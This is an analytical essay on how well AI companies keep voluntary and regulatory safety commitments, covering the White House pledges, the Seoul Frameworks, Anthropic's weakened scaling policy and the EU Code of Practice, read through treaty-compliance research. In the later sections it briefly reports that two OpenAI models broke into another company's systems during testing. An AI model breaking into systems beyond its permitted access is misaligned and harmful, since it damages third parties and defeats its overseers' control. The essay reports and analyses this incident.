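The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (One passage in the study gives the average as 22.9 percent, but 17 fits the individual scores.)

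A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove a company broke its promise. A company with a secret programme to detect disloyal employees would score zero, as would a company with no such programme. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves. Some of the eleven, such as Palantir and Scale AI, also had few model weights of their own to protect.

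The need for secrecy isn't a complete excuse, though. Anthropic said it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls. Other companies could probably have disclosed as much without helping an attacker.

Companies averaged 34 percent on the commitment to encourage outsiders to report flaws, and eight scored zero. A zero here is stronger evidence of inaction than a zero on a commitment that companies can keep without publicity. Few people will respond to a bounty they don't know about, so a company that offers one has good reason to announce it.

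The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. If a company had 11 points out of 30, or 37 percent, and four of those points were for marking content its models can't produce, excluding them would leave it with 7 out of 26, or 27 percent. The eight companies that made such models still averaged 84 percent, so marking was a strength for most of them.

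Journalists reached similar results with a different method. On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing.

None of this shows that the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues didn't score the companies before they signed, or score similar companies that never signed. Their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first pledges, so a company could get a point for something it was already doing.

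The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Two extra months can't explain much of that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. All sixteen companies also got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. Downs and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which parties comply best with promises that require little of them.

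Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require each company to report what it did for every commitment, for example after six months. Such reports could also help show what a company changed because of its promise.

### Who published a Framework?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, because companies promised to publish a Framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. A month after the summit, METR counted twelve companies that had done so. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined just before the summit.

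Eight of the twenty signatories are missing from METR's list of published Frameworks. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing that METR counted. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not published a Framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one only for AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that did not keep the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

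The total didn't rise in the following year. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, still counted twelve companies with Frameworks in March 2026.

The deadline seems to have mattered to the companies that met it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies announced more than half of these Frameworks in 2025. Since METR had counted twelve by March, at least seven probably appeared in the first three months of the year. Companies that missed the deadline faced bad publicity but no penalty, and apparently few felt much pressure to catch up.

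### Do the Frameworks deliver what Seoul asked for?

A company can publish a Framework on time and still leave out much of what it promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the Seoul promise. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

The Midas Project included Meta and xAI among the ten, although METR lists both as having published a Framework. The two sources differ because METR recorded whether a document existed, while The Midas Project also judged its contents. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including those with the best grades.

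Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve published Frameworks a median score of 18 percent and reached a similar conclusion about thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. This is a serious weakness because the Frameworks were supposed to make thresholds clear enough for someone to tell when a model had crossed them.

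Outsiders can't always determine whether a company has followed its own Framework, even if they know what it did, because the wording often leaves so much to the company's discretion. For example, if a Framework says the company "may consider" pausing development when a model becomes too dangerous, the company can test a dangerous model, hold a meeting to consider a pause, and continue without breaking its commitment. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of language in most Frameworks, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

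The immaturity of AI safety research explains only part of this. The researchers found the widest gap in risk governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions. A company that copied the best existing provision on each governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, but the median score was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, a practice that AI companies could borrow from banking or aviation without solving any new scientific problem.

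### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the published Frameworks, contained a promise much like the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model above a company's own thresholds. The policy paired capability levels with safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a weaker promise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. For example, it still promises to maintain its existing safeguards, but now only recommends strong protection against governments stealing model weights.

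Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could help a team of experts create a pathogen far deadlier than Covid, and the company can't show that its safeguards would stop them.

- **Under the old policy**, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it used an exception.
- **Under the new policy**, it would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and explain the risk in a public report, but it could still release the model.

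If Anthropic justified the release largely by arguing that it added little to the risk from competitors' models, the report would need approval from Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund explain that the first version, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It promised that it would then press the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that it had promised to pause whatever its competitors did.

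Version 3.0 retains two promises to delay a highly capable model. Anthropic would delay if it had a clear lead, or if all its serious competitors could make a strong case that they had contained catastrophic risk. In both cases, it would wait until it could make a strong case for its own safety measures or match its competitors' protections. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

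### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on every leading developer. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

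Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

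Anthropic also doubts that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND has defined a security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers that level impossible for now and expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic had hoped governments would act before its models became that dangerous, but found that they had moved slowly.

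Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy reduces that incentive, and Anthropic now promises to publish Risk Reports every three to six months and to say openly in them when it considers a risk high.

These arguments are serious, but they are also reasons not to rely on voluntary promises. Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but became more positive, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their policies without adding similar reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many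 outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. These filters have been part of its stronger safeguards since May 2025. This is a good sign for voluntary frameworks in general, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the Seoul commitments, because Anthropic first adopted its policy eight months before them.

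### Did the change break the Seoul promise?

In Seoul, Anthropic promised not to deploy a model if it can't keep the model's risks below its threshold. The promise has no exception for what competitors do, even if a less careful company is about to release something similar. Anthropic's new policy would allow the release in some of these cases. On a plain reading, the policy no longer meets this part of the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* still lists as related to its approach to risk.

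AGORA's copy of the Seoul text says that companies' approaches may evolve with the science, as long as they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Anthropic could cite this clause in its defence, since it explained its changes at length. But the clause more easily covers a new way of keeping the promise, such as a better test or threshold, than a decision not to be bound by it.

Another possible defence is that each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic could decide that a risk is tolerable because competitors already expose the world to it. That would comply with the wording of the Seoul text, but the threshold would move whenever a competitor became less careful.

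The evidence suggests that Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested. Nobody has shown that the company released a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds. In February, Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. It has since revised the policy further, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4.

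The change doesn't affect what Anthropic accepted by signing the Code, under which it still has to justify its releases to the AI Office.

### What companies have published under the Code

Of the nine Seoul signatories that accepted the Code's Safety and Security chapter, all except IBM and Mistral were already on METR's list of published Frameworks in December 2025. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a Framework, but it could comply fully with the Code by sending one privately to the AI Office. It would have to publish a summary only if that were necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

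Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents on how they meet legal requirements. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, mainly in response to SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish such a document. Anthropic also uses the framework to address the Code, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

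These two documents can cover different risks. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code requires every risk assessment to cover both, so Anthropic has to deal with them elsewhere. Someone who read only the well-known voluntary policy could therefore misunderstand what the company owes the AI Office.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, about two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The framework covers all four risks that the Code requires firms to address, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to METR, OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework covers only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

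This is one of the clearest visible changes since the Code came out, especially on manipulation. But OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work and says the new document applies relevant parts of that framework to legal obligations. The document shows that OpenAI now writes about more risks, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the company runs more or better tests.

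Neither publication is good evidence of what the Code achieves alone, because both companies were also responding to the Californian law, which imposes a firmer duty to publish than the Code does.

### OpenAI's account of its compliance

On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a statement about its work under the EU rules. It mentions testing before release, outside experts who try to make the company's models misbehave, and cooperation with the American and British government institutes that test AI. It also describes a programme that gives European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure access to OpenAI's most advanced models for cybersecurity.

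Much of this predates the Code. OpenAI stresses that it has tested models and published system cards (its reports on new models) for years, and its Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. The statement is therefore better evidence that OpenAI already did some of what the Code requires than that the Code changed its conduct.

OpenAI's statement also contains too little detail for readers to check compliance. OpenAI doesn't go through the Code's measures one by one, give results from a Model Report or say whether it met the deadlines. It also doesn't mention the Hugging Face break-in, which the company had disclosed the same month. A company may have good reasons to leave such details out of a general statement, but without them readers learn little about whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

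### Most of the record is confidential

No signatory seems to have published anything it identifies as a Model Report summary under the Code. Some companies publish similar information under other names. OpenAI's system cards contain some of this information, and Williams and Freund find Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what companies are expected to give the AI Office.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest public substitute. They may tell readers more than a brief summary would in one respect, because the company promises to explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. But Anthropic decides what to remove from the public version. It must get an outside review only if it has removed important information from a report and that report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI. When Anthropic introduced the reports,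 it said its current models didn't yet require an outside review.

The AI Office receives far more information than the public does. If one signatory sends a thorough Model Report on the day it releases a model and another sends a thin one three weeks late, outsiders see no difference unless at least one of them publishes a summary. Because the public record covers only part of what the Code requires, a lack of published evidence is an even weaker sign that a firm broke its commitments than a zero was in the White House study.

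No independent group has assessed how well signatories comply with the Code either, since Stelling and colleagues looked only at published Frameworks. The AI Office has asked companies for more information since August, but by early December it had not published a judgment on any company's Framework or Model Report.

| Promise | What can be observed? | By whom? | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
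| **White House commitments** | Companies' own accounts of what they do | Anyone | An average score of 53%, and 17% on protecting model weights |
| **Seoul: publish a Framework** | Whether a Framework exists and what it contains | Anyone | 12 of 20 companies published one; the median quality score was 18% |
| **Seoul: don't deploy above the threshold** | The company's policy, and any test results it releases | Anyone for published material; only the company for the rest | Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause; no proven case of a release above a threshold |
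| **The Code: write and follow a Framework** | The full Framework, and any published version | The AI Office for the full text; anyone for published versions | OpenAI and Anthropic have published compliance frameworks; no public assessment of whether signatories follow theirs |
| **The Code: send Model Reports and report incidents** | Risk assessments, test results, safeguards and dates | The AI Office | No published findings on any company's compliance |

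## How much of the difference comes from delegation?

Because of the AI Office's authority, companies that signed the Code send the Office documents that nobody had a right to see under the pledges. Other changes since 2025 may have different causes, because the Code is also more precise than the pledges and is backed by the Act. It also came later, when companies had more capable models and more experience testing them.

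### Why a third party should matter

Guzman, a scholar of international law, describes three ways for states to make an agreement more credible. They can make it legally binding, require disputes to go to a third party, or set up monitoring. Each leaves a state worse off if it breaks the agreement, so states should be more likely to comply.

Suppose a company could save €20 million by skipping tests it has promised to run. In the table, the legal penalty represents obligation and the inspector represents delegation, although in practice someone also needs the authority to impose the penalty.

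| What stands behind the promise | Chance that someone finds out | Loss if someone does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company's reputation | 10% | €50 million | **€5 million** |
| A legal penalty but no inspector | 10% | €150 million | **€15 million** |
| An inspector but no legal penalty | 30% | €50 million | **€15 million** |
| An inspector and a legal penalty | 30% | €150 million | **€45 million** |

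Skipping the tests costs more than it saves only in the last case. The expected loss rises by €40 million from the first row to the last. The inspector adds €10 million of this if introduced before the penalty, and €30 million if introduced after it. Delegation therefore accounts for a quarter or three quarters of the difference, depending on the order, and both answers are correct. Delegation's share probably depends on the order for the Code too, since a formal request for information would have less effect without the threat of a fine.

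An inspector matters most when outsiders can't see what the parties are doing. Dai, who studies how treaty bodies gather information, gives the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose organisation carries out routine and special inspections. Outsiders can't easily see an AI company's unpublished test results either, and the company has little reason to volunteer the bad ones.

A third party can also settle what vague wording means before one side stretches it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed certain radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, but didn't define how far inland the periphery reached. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) recounts that the Soviet Union built radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border and the United States didn't react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.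 Some observers thought the American silence contributed to the choice of site. A body with authority to interpret "periphery" could have objected to the earlier radars.

This kind of authority has drawbacks too. Abbott and colleagues don't consider more legalization better in itself. They cite an argument by two of them, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, that softer arrangements may best accommodate parties with diverse interests. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it takes longer to agree on, takes away more of the parties' independence, and can fix rules in place before anyone knows whether they work. The first seven companies made their White House commitments in July 2023, two years before the Act's duties applied to any of their models.

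### Are companies unwilling or unable?

Chayes and Chayes, leading members of the managerial school that Downs and colleagues criticised, argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They say officials follow rules partly out of routine, because weighing the pros and cons afresh each time would tie up scarce staff, and partly because anyone who proposes an outright violation struggles to persuade colleagues. They cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign policy that found only forty interesting cases in which keeping an inconvenient commitment was seriously in question.

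When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes mostly blame ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. They consider sanctions costly and hard to organise, and doubt that they are useful. They admit that nobody can prove that states generally tend to comply, and treat this as a working assumption that helps people look for practical remedies.

Two problems in the AI record fit this view, and a fine wouldn't have solved either. The researchers who scored the White House commitments disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, partly because the wording was so loose. Anthropic couldn't tell from its tests whether some of its models had become dangerous in biology.

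Delegation explains other parts of the difference poorly. The Seoul promise to publish a Framework by a set date was clear, and a company the size of IBM or Samsung could surely have written one on severe risks. Anthropic also deliberately dropped its unilateral promise to pause, mainly because of what its competitors might do.

The managerial view is more compatible with delegation than it first appears. Chayes and Chayes point out that domestic courts can settle disputes about what a rule means, whereas treaty parties often have to settle them themselves. If ambiguity causes most failures to comply, a third party that can resolve it should help, even if it never punishes anyone. The AI Office seems to work partly on this theory. Before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission said it held its compliance dialogues to improve companies' practices and would, if anything, intensify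 them after August 2026.

### Weak and captured regulators

*The Concept of International Delegation* distinguishes eight kinds of authority that states can delegate, including monitoring and enforcement, adjudication, regulation, and research and advice. In the EU, the AI Office monitors and enforces, the scientific panel mainly advises, and the Commission can give some work to outside experts. The paper warns that a theory about one kind of delegation may not hold for another, so evidence that companies answer information requests wouldn't show that fines make models safer.

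A regulator may also do much less than its powers allow. Abbott and colleagues note that political pressure and informal norms can obscure how much authority an institution has in practice. The AI Office has a small safety team and faces threats from Washington, so its score of 6–7 for rule-making and implementation could easily overstate its influence.

A body can also do more than its formal mandate covers. The formal mandate of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's High Commissioner on National Minorities covered only conflict prevention. In practice, according to Abbott and colleagues, the commissioner also actively promoted respect for legal norms.

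A regulator that has come to serve the industry it supervises could be worse than a weak one. The US aviation regulator had full legal authority over Boeing's 737 MAX, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work before two of the planes crashed. The AI Office faces a similar risk because it depends on companies for most of what it knows about their models. If it accepted thin Model Reports, the public might trust a model more than they would with no regulator. No public evidence shows that it has done this, but outsiders can't read the reports, so they would struggle to notice.

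### Do agreements constrain their parties or screen them?

Treaty researchers have worked on the same problem for years. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for current transactions, such as imports. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that accepting Article VIII made countries up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose these restrictions.

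Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to test whether the commitment had changed these countries or only selected those that would have complied anyway. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76 percent. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. The Fund had usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

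Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. If sick people take it and healthy people don't, comparing the two groups reveals little about whether it works. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but less easily for something like a government's political will. Von Stein tried to correct for such hidden differences with a statistical model, which cut the estimated effect to 13 points. Von Stein concludes that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

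In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue that a treaty can attract mostly countries that mean to comply and still constrain them. Signing puts their reputation at stake, which gives them a reason to keep their word when breaking it later becomes tempting. Countries may also change their conduct early because they plan to sign, in which case part of the improvement before signing would be an effect of the treaty.

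Simmons and Hopkins also ran von Stein's model with and without its correction for hidden differences. For a country one year after its last restriction, the estimate was 16.4 points without the correction and 12.9 with it, so the correction explains only about 3.5 points of the 14-point gap between the two studies. Most of the rest came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time. When Simmons and Hopkins instead compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original 27 points.

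The reply makes a convincing case that screening doesn't rule out constraint, but it doesn't settle how large the effect was. The 95 percent interval around the estimate of 12.9 runs from −3.5 to 28.5, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one. These researchers had 3,100 yearly observations, far more than anyone studying the Code can get from about ten leading AI companies and four months of enforcement.

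The Fund held annual consultations with countries that hadn't accepted Article VIII and pressed them to lift their restrictions too. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a legal commitment matters when the Fund monitors every country. Even settling it wouldn't show what the Fund itself achieved.

### Comparisons that change less at once

The Code differs from the pledges in obligation, precision and delegation at once, so comparing them doesn't isolate the regulator's effect. Some narrower comparisons come closer, but each has its own flaw.

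| Comparison | Main difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and the companies that signed the Code | Signing, and the detail that comes with it | Companies chose whether to sign |
| The AI Office before and after August 2026 | Enforcement powers | Recent incidents, the end of promised leniency |
| The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026 | Outside auditors | The administration, the companies and their models |
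| Anthropic's own policy and its duties under the Code | Legal backing and a regulator | The content of the promises |

Meta refused to sign the Code but has the same regulator as the signatories, much like the countries that hadn't accepted Article VIII. Comparing Meta with the signatories tests the value of signing, because delegation is the same for both. If the AI Office found that Meta tests its models as thoroughly as Google does, the regulator's authority might be enough without a signature, or Meta might have run the tests anyway. The AI Office has published nothing on how Meta complies, so even this limited comparison isn't possible yet.

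The start of enforcement is a better test of delegation, because the Commission's powers changed while model providers' legal duties and the Code's text stayed much the same. From August 2025 to August 2026, companies had duties under the Act but the Commission couldn't enforce them. One visible difference since then is that the AI Office could follow up unanswered informal questions about copyright with formal requests.

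It is harder to tell whether companies behave differently. They knew throughout the first year that fines were coming, so some probably prepared early, as Simmons and Hopkins suggest states do. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework two months before enforcement began. Comparing companies before and after that date would miss such changes and underestimate the effect of the enforcement powers.

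A before-and-after comparison could also overestimate the effect of the new powers, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents at about the same time. Suppose a company answered six of the AI Office's ten questions before August and nine afterwards. If it also increased its answers to a foreign institute with no legal powers from six to eight, the incidents probably explain two of the three extra answers, leaving only one for the new powers to explain. Nobody outside the companies and the institutions they deal with has the figures for such a calculation.

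The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) shows what companies will promise without legal obligation. Meta signed the pact, dated 29 September 2026, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a single page that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", which puts it at 0–1 on the obligation ladder.

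The Accord originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed to some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls follow by 31 January 2027. The wording on board oversight is weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

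The promise to hire an auditor is fairly precise, because anyone can check whether a company has done it. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor may see confidential material, but it works for the company that hired it and can't order changes. This arrangement is at most confidential monitoring, which scores 2 on the rule-making and implementation ladder. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The score could rise if that board gets real authority.

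If the auditors prove as thorough as the AI Office, law and regulators will look less necessary. But the first deadlines hadn't arrived by 6 December. Four of the six companies had also accepted at least the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so good results from the Accord could be partly due to the Code.

**Contracts with evaluators** are a private form of delegation. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI signed contracts that gave outside evaluators access inside their companies. Unlike a pledge, a contract is legally binding. An evaluator working inside a company may also learn things that a regulator wouldn't think to ask about in a letter. But the public can't enforce the contract, and the company can decide not to renew it, which gives an evaluator who wants to stay a reason to soften criticism.

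These contracts may not show that companies will open up without a regulator. Both companies had signed the Code, which calls for independent outside evaluation, and the AI Office's first formal requests in August covered how much access such evaluators get, so the companies may have wanted a good answer to give.

Anthropic's two sets of promises allow a comparison within one company. When it weakened its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, its duties under the Act and its commitments under the Code stayed the same. We would expect this if outside authority makes commitments harder to drop. But Anthropic never promised the AI Office that it would pause regardless of what its competitors did. It may also have revised the confidential Framework it sends to the AI Office without outsiders seeing the change.

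### Other pressures on the same companies

California's SB 53 is probably the most important alternative to the Code as an explanation for what companies publish. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance frameworks address both. The law also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. A company that has built a reporting system for California can use much of it to report to the AI Office.

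The content of a document sometimes shows which law prompted it. OpenAI's framework covers harmful manipulation, which the Code requires but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, so that part probably comes from the Code. This is better evidence that the Code's precision made a difference than that delegation did, because OpenAI could have been following the text rather than worrying about the regulator.

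SB 53 also doesn't count against delegation in general, though it may count against the claim that the EU's regulator made the difference. California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, so if it changed what companies did, a public authority was again part of the reason.

The US government has also pressed companies over new models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 aims to reduce burdensome regulation and to work with companies on protecting information systems, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The administration also has a framework for reviewing frontier models, which it still hadn't published in September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release.

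This secrecy makes it hard to separate the US government's influence from the EU's. If a company delays a model for another month of hacking tests, the cause could be the AI Office, the US government, the company's own worries, or all three.

Investors and customers can also put pressure on AI developers. Basu reports that OpenAI delayed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", and that Anthropic warned investors of catastrophic risks in its leaked prospectus. A bank or hospital may want evidence of good security before it buys access to a model. Such pressure is plausible, but its size is unknown because it happens mostly in private negotiations. It also probably focuses more on reliability and data protection than on the rare, severe risks that the Safety and Security chapter covers.

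### Disclosure to a regulator

The evidence that delegation matters is strongest for full reports to a regulator. These were new to nearly all companies, and none of the other possible causes explains why they should go to an EU regulator.

The finding is partly true by definition, because companies can't report to a regulator that doesn't exist. Companies also voluntarily disclosed some things to the US government's AI safety institute and in their first-year dialogues with the AI Office. Delegation adds a right for the regulator to request information without relying on a company's goodwill. Public evidence doesn't settle how candid the companies' answers are.

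### Incident follow-up

The evidence is moderate and comes mostly from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. The documents the companies volunteered didn't satisfy the AI Office, so it used its powers to ask for more. Under the Seoul commitments, the companies could have provided nothing further.

The same incidents also prompted the Accord, which has no legal force. Basu presents it as Washington's answer to the recent run of safety failures. The companies agreed to announce by 31 December how they will introduce controls against models getting into systems in unexpected ways. These controls could prevent future break-ins, but the Accord gives nobody a right to answers about the earlier ones. The AI Office has that right if the Act covers what happened during testing, but whether it does is disputed. Two companies are also a small sample, and the AI Office hasn't published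 what it learned or whether either company made changes because of its questions.

### Safer conduct

There is very little evidence that the AI Office's authority has made companies behave more safely. Two of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems after OpenAI had signed the Code and almost a year after the Act's duties began to apply. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. If that is right, binding duties and a detailed Code weren't enough on their own. The AI Office had no enforcement powers at the time, so the incident doesn't show that enforcement fails.

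The period since August could eventually provide better evidence, but serious incidents are too rare for a few months without one to mean much. If leading companies together averaged two a year, at random times, there would be roughly a 50 percent chance of none in any given four-month period, even if enforcement had no effect.

Full compliance with the Code wouldn't guarantee that risks stay low enough either. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. Under the Code, companies propose their own limits on risk, so they could all comply with limits that are too lenient unless the AI Office is willing to challenge them.
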